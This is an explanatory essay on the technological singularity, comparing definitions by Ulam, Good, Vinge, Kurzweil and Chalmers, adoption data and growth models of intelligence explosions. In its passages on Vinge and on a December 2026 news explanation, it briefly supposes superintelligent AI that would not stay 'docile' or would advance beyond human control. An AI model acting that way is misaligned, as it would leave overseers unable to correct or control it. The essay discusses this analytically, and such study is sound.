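# Singularity, Takeoff and AI Adoption: What Would Count as a Turning Point for Society

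## What kinds of threshold can AI cross?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the singularity is a proposed turning point after which technological change is too fast or too strange for earlier expectations to hold. Writers disagree about what would count as reaching it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, a series of national surveys, about 61% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2026, and they used it for about 5% of all working hours.

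Generative AI draws on existing text, images and other data to make new content, and most people first tried it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The two survey figures are compatible because the 61% counts people, while the 5% measures time. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much toward the 61% as someone who works with one all day. A writer could still cite the higher figure as a sign that society has reached a turning point, or the lower one as a sign that it hasn't, but neither measures how capable the systems are.

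### Capability, adoption and society

A threshold could concern what AI can do, how widely and heavily people use it, or how the economy and institutions work. AI systems could gain a new ability, such as running a research project without help. People could take up the systems, in which case both the adoption rate (the share of a stated group that used the technology within a stated period) and the intensity of use (how much they used it) matter. The economy and institutions could also change, for example through faster growth, a different split of income between workers and owners, or new ways of running courts and schools.

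Altman (2025) distinguishes advances in AI capability from changes in daily life. *The Gentle Singularity* says that "the takeoff has started", where takeoff means the climb from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it, but also acknowledges that people still die of disease and that most people do not talk to AI all day.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society. Their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the chain into inventing new methods, turning them into products, and adoption. They expect each stage to move on its own timescale. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people then have to use it. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted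 that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

Capability and adoption can even increase greatly together while the economy grows much as before. The internet became far more capable and reached most people in rich countries, yet *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that it barely affected gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Still, few people who remember life before the internet would say that society stayed the same. Tracking how newspapers earn money or how couples meet would have revealed a large change, even though GDP shows almost none.

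Sometimes the economy does follow, but late. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient, according to History News Network, which draws on the economic historian Paul David. Factories of the time stacked their floors around one steam engine, with drive belts that all ran at the same speed. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, by David and Wright, places the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War and traces it to a new way of running factories around the electric dynamo. Part of the delay was slow adoption, however. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive at the turn of the century, according to David's figures in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and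 ChatGPT*. So electricity in 1900 is a poor example of a widely adopted technology that failed to raise productivity.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the view that AI will transform society faster than earlier technologies did into three claims. The first is that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI. The second is that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. The third is that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Each claim predicts both a change and how fast it will happen, so a person can accept the change and doubt the speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take roughly this position on society at large. They call AI transformative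 and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast society transforms.

The disagreement affects what is worth measuring. Someone who accepts all three of the claims that Williams lists can track capability alone and expect the rest to follow. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, adoption and institutions need to be tracked separately, because AI could plausibly pass every test researchers set while output per worker hardly changed.

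### AGI and superintelligence

Discussions of AI capability often refer to two thresholds, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, though there is no agreed test for either. AGI is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual activity.

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularised "AGI" in 2002, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a collection of competing definitions. Goertzel meant systems with some self-understanding and autonomy that could learn to solve problems nobody had foreseen when the systems were built. In 2018, OpenAI instead defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

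AI as Normal Technology sorts definitions of AGI by what they refer to and finds problems with each kind. OpenAI's definition refers to an effect on the world, so a system can't be tested against it in a laboratory. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Other definitions refer to a system's inner workings, such as whether it really understands or can plan, which researchers struggle to observe. The most common kind relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but developers can raise a benchmark score without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that reaching AGI would not be a milestone, unlike the atomic bomb, which unmistakably worked and had immediate consequences.

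They wrote that in 2025 about a much weaker generation of models, but the point about definitions does not depend on how capable the models are. The further conclusion is less secure, because a capability threshold could matter a great deal if it set off a feedback loop in which AI improved AI. The essay concedes that such a loop might have some sudden effects, but adds that definitions of AGI do not capture this possibility, since a system might meet one of them and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting one. Toner (2026) suggests that people who expect a phase change drop the term "AGI", name the milestone they think will trigger the change, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why it would.

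"Superintelligence" is used even more loosely. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump proposed it at the United Nations in September 2026 as a new name for the most advanced AI of the day. By that definition, AI has already crossed the threshold. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), the University of Sydney academics Riemer and Peter object to the idea of surpassing human intelligence because they see no single scale on which to rank people and machines. AI drafts a contract better than nearly anyone but fails at things any child can do. This is a good objection to one overall score, but it is weaker against a list of separate activities, because a researcher can check each one and count how many AI does better than people.

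### Growth, curves and jumps

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at the current rate. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every T years reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. For modest rates, the doubling time in years is approximately 70 divided by the yearly percentage growth, so something that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years.

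ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled in 2025, from under 400 million in January to nearly 800 million, by the count in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). Four more doublings would give almost 13 billion users, well over the number of people alive. Adoption therefore tends to follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens, and flattens out near a ceiling. The textbook version is the logistic curve, in which the growth of N users towards a ceiling K is

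dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where r is the initial growth rate. While N is small the bracket is close to 1, and the curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. Growth is fastest when N reaches half of K, and after that it fades.

Nobody knows K in advance, so a temporary slowdown is easy to mistake for the top of the S-curve. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took a year to grow from 100 to 200 million. They attribute the slowdown to a shortage of further curious early users. That may well be right for 2023, but according to Epoch AI's figures the user base later doubled, then nearly doubled again, so the slowdown was not the top of the curve.

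A threshold is a stated value or pattern of a stated variable that people take to mark a new state. A discontinuity is a change much larger or faster than the variable's earlier trend predicts. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures discontinuities in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a variable rose by 2 a year until it reached 600, then rose to 800 over the next five years. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. By this method, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages across the ocean more than 2,000 years ahead of trend.

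The group found jumps of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, but such jumps are probably less common than that suggests. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain them, and it treats the result as something like an upper limit.

A variable can also cross a famous threshold without a large jump. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs went from the level of a good club player to beating any human. In that time the best program's rating, on the Swedish list that AI Impacts used, never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* estimates that a jump in 2007 was worth a little over five years. Other changes appear as a change in growth rate. Soon after the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book output in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

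### What makes a threshold claim testable

Testing a claim that AI has crossed a threshold requires a variable, a level or pattern that the variable must reach, a baseline for comparison, and a date by which the change should show. Most public claims lack at least two of these.

Claims about a threshold often don't name the variable, so readers supply their own. When Altman made his remark in July, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez explained it as the point where AI surpasses humans. In December, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) explained it as the point where AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the others. The choice of variable can also determine whether a development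 counts as a jump. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but it is not clear that they were any advance in energy per dollar.

A threshold can be a level, such as half of all working hours, or a pattern, such as a growth rate that rises for five years in a row. Either kind needs a reason to think it matters, because people can reach a level they thought decisive and find that little changes. In a 2026 note, Narayanan recalled that many people expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point. He observed that they ship software moderately faster, and that it remains unclear how much better off the users are.

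Whether a change counts as a jump depends on the baseline. If the earlier trend is projected as a straight line or an exponential, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped by more than ten years' progress eleven times on one measure and six times on another. If the trend is projected as a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate rises as the quantity itself rises, there are no such jumps. For AI, the baseline might be the previous trend, an earlier technology at the same age, or an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and the choice can change the conclusion drawn from the same data.

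When a prediction has no date, the person who made it can always say it will come true later. By December Altman was placing the world "on the eve of the singularity", which is a stage before being in it. Neither statement came with a measure or a deadline, so it is hard to say what had changed in between. Sceptics have a version of this problem. Asked what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be pretty much like the world in 2025. That answer gives a date and a baseline but doesn't specify what to measure or how much change would prove it wrong, so almost any outcome short of upheaval would fit it.

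The claim "AI has changed everything" has none of the four parts. "Everything" is not a specific variable, and "changed" could mean a shift of 1% or a different form of society. There is no baseline, so the comparison could be with 2022 or with a present in which nobody had built ChatGPT. "Has" implies that the change is already visible, but not since when. Filling in the missing parts produces several claims, one for each kind of threshold. The levels and dates below are only illustrations.

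| Kind of threshold | Variable | Level or pattern | Baseline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of a fixed set of professional tasks that AI completes unaided to an expert's standard | 90% | The best system of 2022 on the same tasks | End of 2027 |
| Adoption | Share of all working hours in which people use generative AI | 25% | Personal computers at the same age | End of 2028 |
| Economy and institutions | Yearly growth in output per hour worked | Double the baseline, five years running | Average growth from 2000 to 2019 | End of 2032 |

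Each row could be true while the other two are false. The adoption row was false in August 2026, when the share of working hours was about 5%. That share would have to double a little more than twice for the row to become true.

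## What have writers meant by the singularity?

Some writers have used "singularity" to mean a change in machines, others a change in human life, and others the moment when people can no longer foresee either. An event can therefore meet one definition and be far from meeting another.

### The main definitions

The earliest use comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation about how accelerating technological progress and changes in the way people live seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. He is paraphrasing the conversation, and he doesn't mention machine intelligence. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function doesn't settle towards any value, not even infinity.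 Ulam doesn't explain whether he or von Neumann had that meaning in mind, though it would suit a future that nobody can extrapolate.

Anyone checking whether this singularity had arrived would first have to decide which human affairs must stop. Paid work, nation states and family life are candidates, and they could end at different times or not at all. Ulam also gives no cause or date, so a historian could argue that the spread of farming was already such a singularity.

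In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century.

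This definition is stricter than the argument requires. A machine that outdid people only at designing machines could start the loop, even if it was mediocre at law or history. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, allows that runaway growth might begin before AI matches human intelligence in general, because AI might be better at developing AI than at other things.

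The loop also has a condition that Good didn't spell out, which is that the gains have to hold up. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 50% more intelligent and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The machine could then improve itself forever without becoming twice as intelligent as it was at the start. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) uses an example of this kind to argue that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. It also matters how much of the process AI can improve, and an observer would have to know which parts to watch. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs better chip production as well.

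Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" into wider use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". The superhuman mind could be a computer, a computer network that "wakes up", a person closely linked to a computer, or a biologically enhanced human. Vinge would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Once it does, "our models must be discarded". He also quotes Good's remark that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, including the condition, which later writers often cut, that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under ...". Vinge doubts that it would be anyone's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

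Vinge is unusual in listing signs that would show whether the singularity was coming. As it approached, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas would become commonplace within months instead of decades. If it was not going to happen, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design work. People would then have very powerful machines, but these would not lead to runaway improvement.

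The early symptoms don't meet Vinge's definition by themselves, since automation could put many professionals out of work without any mind being superhuman. It is harder to say what would show that people's models had failed. One could keep forecasting things like life expectancy and economic growth with the same methods and watch for the forecasts to all go wrong at about the same time, though a world war might also cause that.

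In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicted that computers would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and that tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain would then extend people's own intelligence until there was no distinction between human and machine. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he made this merger central to the definition. People would add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to their brains, which he still expected around 2045. By that definition, a machine that outperformed every living person would not count as the singularity if everyone's brain stayed as it was.

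The date comes largely from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. Kurzweil put the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then provide at least

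10¹⁷ × (10¹² / 10³) = 10²⁶

calculations per second, as much as all of humanity. Kurzweil did not count this as the singularity. He placed it in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and each year's machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the later milestone would transform society when the earlier one would not. That is a fair complaint, because nothing in the calculation makes a factor of a billion special.

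Kurzweil estimates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the 2024 book as in 2005, so the levelling-off in hardware that Vinge named as a sign against the singularity did not come. But the website of *The Singularity Is Near* also gives a marker that has little to do with hardware, which is technical progress too fast for people with unenhanced brains to follow. People could reach that point decades before anyone merged with a computer, or without anyone ever doing so.

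The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took up Good's argument and separated its stages. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he suggests is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

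1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research, prevents people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers notes that people also use "singularity" loosely, for ever-faster change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly, for a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. He uses a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion through Good's loop, whether or not either becomes infinite. He measures intelligence by what a system does, so nobody would need to decide whether the machine was conscious. The last stage would be hard to confirm, because human examiners might be unable to mark answers so far beyond them.

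### Three schools of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, divided discussions of the singularity into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating change school, in which Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

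Vinge represents the event horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nobody outside can see. Its core claim is that minds more intelligent than ours will create a future that differs in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only an equally good mind could know what a superhuman mind will do. For example, anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

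Yudkowsky places Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school, whose core claim is Good's feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. AI would then rapidly reach superintelligence before hitting physical limits.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the technology of 2099, but machines surpass people long before then. If the future after that point is unpredictable, the forecast is worthless. If there has been an intelligence explosion, the forecast is much too low, because machines that think at the speed of transistors have taken over the research. An intelligence explosion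 also fits poorly with complete unpredictability, since to expect a rapid climb to superintelligence is to make a prediction.

This affects how to read a graph of AI progress. A capability that stays on its old exponential trend is evidence of smooth acceleration rather than an explosion already under way, while one that rises far above the trend is evidence of an explosion. Kendiukhov suggests watching for growth that bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. The same smooth curve can't show both that the singularity will arrive on schedule and that AI has started to improve itself explosively.

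The claim that nothing after the singularity can be predicted is the least plausible of the strong claims. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's moves but can be fairly confident that it will win. Kurzweil makes the milder claim that seeing past the singularity's event horizon is difficult but not impossible. Good declined to guess what principles later machines would devise, but he was sure that the machines would far surpass human intelligence.

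Vinge and Kurzweil don't fit neatly into the schools. Vinge based his dates largely on hardware trends, and he expected an intellectual runaway as well as an unknowable future. Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles. It is therefore safer to identify the claim a writer is making than to assign the writer to a school.

Yudkowsky is more critical of definitions that come without an argument. The Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before its development starts to slow. This is the midpoint of an S-curve, which people could identify only in hindsight. Yudkowsky objects that the definition gives no reason to find the moment interesting.

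### Do careful accounts share three traits?

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a think tank called the Sapience Project, Amnon Eden (2016) concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century involve acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Eden uses "acceleration" to mean a rising rate of growth in some quantity, which may be intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, depending on the author. A discontinuity is a turning point in human history that people can't see beyond, and it could last a few hours or several decades. The superintelligence could be a machine or an enhanced human. Eden thinks much of the confusion about the singularity comes from mixing up the two, because writers usually present superintelligent machines as a threat and superintelligent humans as a triumph.

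Kurzweil's account is hard to fit to this proposal. He writes that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates stay finite. If a discontinuity is a jump ahead of trend, his curve can't contain one, because the curve is the trend. He also describes a "knee" at which exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. But where the knee appears on an ordinary exponential curve depends on the scale of the graph, and on a logarithmic scale it disappears.

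Kurzweil expects a break in people's ability to keep up, but only from the viewpoint of people without enhanced brains. His view therefore fits Eden's description if "discontinuity" means a limit to understanding, but not if it means a departure from trend. The physicist Eric Chaisson's view fits it in neither sense. Eden reports that Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think this step is more important, on a cosmic scale, than earlier leaps in complexity.

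Superintelligence raises a different problem, because societies have passed turning points without it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Both times, ordinary human minds made growth accelerate beyond its earlier trend. Ulam's sentence could describe another change of this kind. According to Kendiukhov, the economist William Nordhaus also treats the singularity as a sharp rise in growth.

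Vinge would not call such a change a singularity. Without superhuman minds, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". So Eden's third trait fits writers on superintelligence, but it partly reflects which accounts he includes. Evidence that society has reached a turning point would not show that anyone had built a superintelligence.

### Weak and strong singularities

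In a weak singularity, as Kendiukhov defines it, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In a strong singularity, it approaches infinity in a finite time.

A weak singularity doesn't require acceleration. If AI improved by the same amount every year, it would eventually pass any fixed human level, but the date depends on how one measures intelligence. Kendiukhov cites estimates of the human brain's speed that run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, and gives about 10¹⁷ for Summit, a leading supercomputer at the time. Summit was already more than 3,000 times as fast as a brain on the lowest estimate, while a brain was 100 million times as fast as Summit on the highest. Raw speed is a crude measure of intelligence, but a better measure would still need an agreed human level for comparison.

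A strong singularity avoids this ambiguity, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level anyone might choose. But nobody could observe one in full. Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits rule out infinite intelligence and uses infinity as a mathematical idealisation of an abrupt change. Hutter also reserves "singularity" for infinite change in finite time, and thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent it.

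Kendiukhov says that Good anticipated the strong version, but this seems to read too much into the passage. Good wrote there that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, without mentioning infinity or a finite date. Chalmers is closer to the text because he leaves open whether Good's loop leads to infinity.

Many people who predict a technological singularity don't predict a strong one. Walsh points out that they argue only for exponential growth, which never produces a mathematical singularity. He compares two functions of time, 1/(1 − t) and 2ᵗ. The first equals 10 when t is 0.9 and 100 when t is 0.99, and it has no value when t is 1. The second has a finite value at every time.

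Walsh calls this a quibble, and it is one as far as the word is concerned, since Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth does not imply infinity and says he uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend at their current level of intelligence. But Walsh's point matters for predicting a date. A forecaster with a hyperbolic curve can use the date at which the formula reaches infinity, but an exponential curve has no such date, so the forecaster has to choose a level on other grounds, as Kurzweil did with his factor of a billion.

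Walsh also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, the same growth is a straight line. This is probably the more serious objection, since intelligence has no agreed unit, whereas economists can count output in dollars. Walsh accepts that superhuman AI is possible. In 2016 he expected it in 30 or 40 years but without runaway growth, which would make it a weak singularity.

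### Recognising it at the time

People might not recognise a singularity even if they agreed on a definition. Vinge thought the event that set it off might surprise the researchers involved, who would believe they were only adjusting some parameters.

Hutter imagines an intelligence explosion in a society of simulated minds that run on faster and faster computers. People outside would at first see the minds speed up and perhaps become more intelligent. Soon these observers would be unable to follow, and they might no longer recognize what they saw as intelligence, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The simulated minds themselves would not notice the speedup if everything around them sped up equally.

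Something similar applies to Kurzweil's version, because enhanced people would keep pace with the technology that enhanced them. He jokes about the difficulty in a dialogue in *The Singularity Is Near*. When a woman in 2004 asks how she will know that the singularity is upon her, Kurzweil says she will have a million emails in her inbox, and she replies that it sounds as if they are just about there.

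Good's loop would be easier to detect, at least in its early stages. Developers could record how much of each new system was designed by AI, how long the work took, and how much better the result was. They could notice that the gains were growing and arriving sooner without understanding every design.

| Author | What changes | What would count as arrival | Could people recognise it at the time? |
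|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as reported by Ulam | Human life in general | Human affairs can't continue as people knew them | Only if they agreed on which affairs matter |
| Good | Who designs machines | An ultraintelligent machine designs better machines, which do the same | Probably, from records of each generation's design |
| Vinge | The most intelligent minds on Earth | A superhuman mind appears and old models of the world fail | Perhaps not at first, even among its creators |
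| Kurzweil | Human brains as well as machines | People merge with AI, around 2045 | The merger, yes; a break in the pace of change, only if they were unenhanced |
| Chalmers | The intelligence of AI systems | AI+ leads to AI++ within decades | AI+ probably; AI++ might exceed any test that people could mark |

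## When does accelerating growth become a singularity?

Growth that keeps speeding up doesn't always lead to a mathematical singularity, a date at which the formula for a quantity reaches infinity. That depends on how strongly the quantity's growth feeds on its present size. Economists often describe the relationship with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the quantity that grows, such as the capability of AI systems, and t is time, so dA/dt is A's rate of increase per year at a given moment. The constant k scales that rate. The exponent r sets how strongly the rate depends on A, since doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^r.

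If r is 0, the yearly rise stays the same and A follows a straight line. If r is below 0, progress slows as A rises. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly rise, which gives exponential growth. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the yearly rise. This is hyperbolic growth, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

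Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. Then A = e^(0.1t) if r is 1, and A = 1/(1 − 0.1t) if r is 2. In both cases, A initially grows at 10% a year.

| r | Type of growth | A at year 5 | A at year 9 | A at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | Infinite |

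At year 5, the hyperbola is only 21% above the exponential, so a researcher with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other. By year 9, it is four times as high as the exponential. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 10 years. The date of the singularity is very sensitive to r. With the same k and starting value, A reaches infinity after 5 years if r is 3, after 100 years if r is 1.1, and after 1,000 years if r is 1.01.

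The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how economists calculate r for AI research. They let A stand for how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and assume that AI does all the research. Doubling A then has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. In this model r = 1 + λ − β, where λ is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is higher the faster new ideas get harder to find. So r is above 1 if λ is greater than β. Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out any increase in the AI's intelligence.

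In Kendiukhov's model, r changes when AI becomes as intelligent as people. Until then people design AI, and afterwards AI designs itself with r equal to 2. As an illustration, he measures intelligence by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that people start out 100 times ahead. AI catches up after about ten years, and its intelligence becomes infinite a little over two years later. If people's lead were ten times larger, the singularity would come less than five years later. But if a more intelligent designer helped only in proportion to the logarithm of its intelligence, there would be no singularity. The growth rate while people are designing AI is consistent with either assumption.

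### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord gives a general test. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f is any function that stays positive. A small rise dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time from the starting value A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity at t*. In the example with r = 2, the integral equals 10 years. For exponential growth it is infinite, because there are infinitely many doublings and each takes the same amount of time.

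The equation dA/dt = kA log A lies between the two. The growth rate is k log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is infinite, so A has a finite value at every date. With a k of 0.1 and a starting value of 2, A reaches about 7 after 10 years, 170 after 20 years and 1.1 million after 30. Ord thinks this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Such cases are rare among smooth equations, because raising A to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

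In smooth equations, however, every gain immediately speeds up further progress. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help them build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, there is no singularity, however much each generation adds, because only finitely many generations fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount.

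If the gains in the r = 2 example arrive once a year, A rises by 0.1A² at the end of each year. In year 10, when the smooth curve becomes infinite, A is about 6. It then reaches roughly 20 in year 12, 400 in year 14 and 16,000 in year 15. This is still faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite.

A singularity therefore requires the generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that they add up to a finite total. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. Each doubling of chip speed makes them work twice as fast, so if the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third 6 months. Infinitely many doublings take 4 years in total. If the generation times were instead 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their sum would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.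 The size of each gain matters much less, because adding just 1 to A on each trip is enough when the generation times halve.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but such gains would probably soon run out if nothing else improved. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened generation times, settle into a much faster exponential, and then slow as AI approached some ceiling.

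A rising growth rate isn't enough to show that a singularity is coming. If a measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every t. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the growth formula, since growth could change later. He still counts an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants AI companies to report their generation times.

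Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models believes the infinity is real. Researchers typically expect a model to fail before the date at which it reaches infinity, because of limits on hardware, training data or intelligence itself. A hyperbola can still be the best description of a period in which capability rises a thousandfold. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) fitted a singularity around 2052 to both population and economic data, and interpreted it as a transition to qualitatively new behaviour.

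AI research could become dangerously fast without a singularity. Ord notes that if AI made this research ten times as fast without otherwise changing its trajectory, developers would make a decade of progress every year.

### What can a single chart show?

A measure can sometimes reach infinity because of how people have defined it. Ord borrows from physics the distinction between coordinate and essential singularities. A coordinate singularity disappears when one measures the same thing differently. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates. The infinity at the black hole's centre is an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes.

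Ord's example from AI is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its one-hour tasks wrong, and this error rate falls by one percentage point a year. At first the system fails once every 10 hours, in year 5 once every 20 hours, and in year 9 once every 100 hours. In year 10 it makes no mistakes, so the mean time between failures is infinite. These values are ten times those in the r = 2 example and follow a hyperbola, while the share of tasks the system gets right rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

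Taking the logarithm of A does not remove the singularity, because if A goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does so at the same date. This partly answers Walsh's objection about the choice of scale. But a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, does remove the singularity.

The evaluation group METR publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ord thinks it behaves somewhat like the mean time between failures. If the time horizon went to infinity, AI could do the kinds of computer task in METR's test at any length with perfect reliability. It might still be worse than people at creative work or at learning from a few examples.

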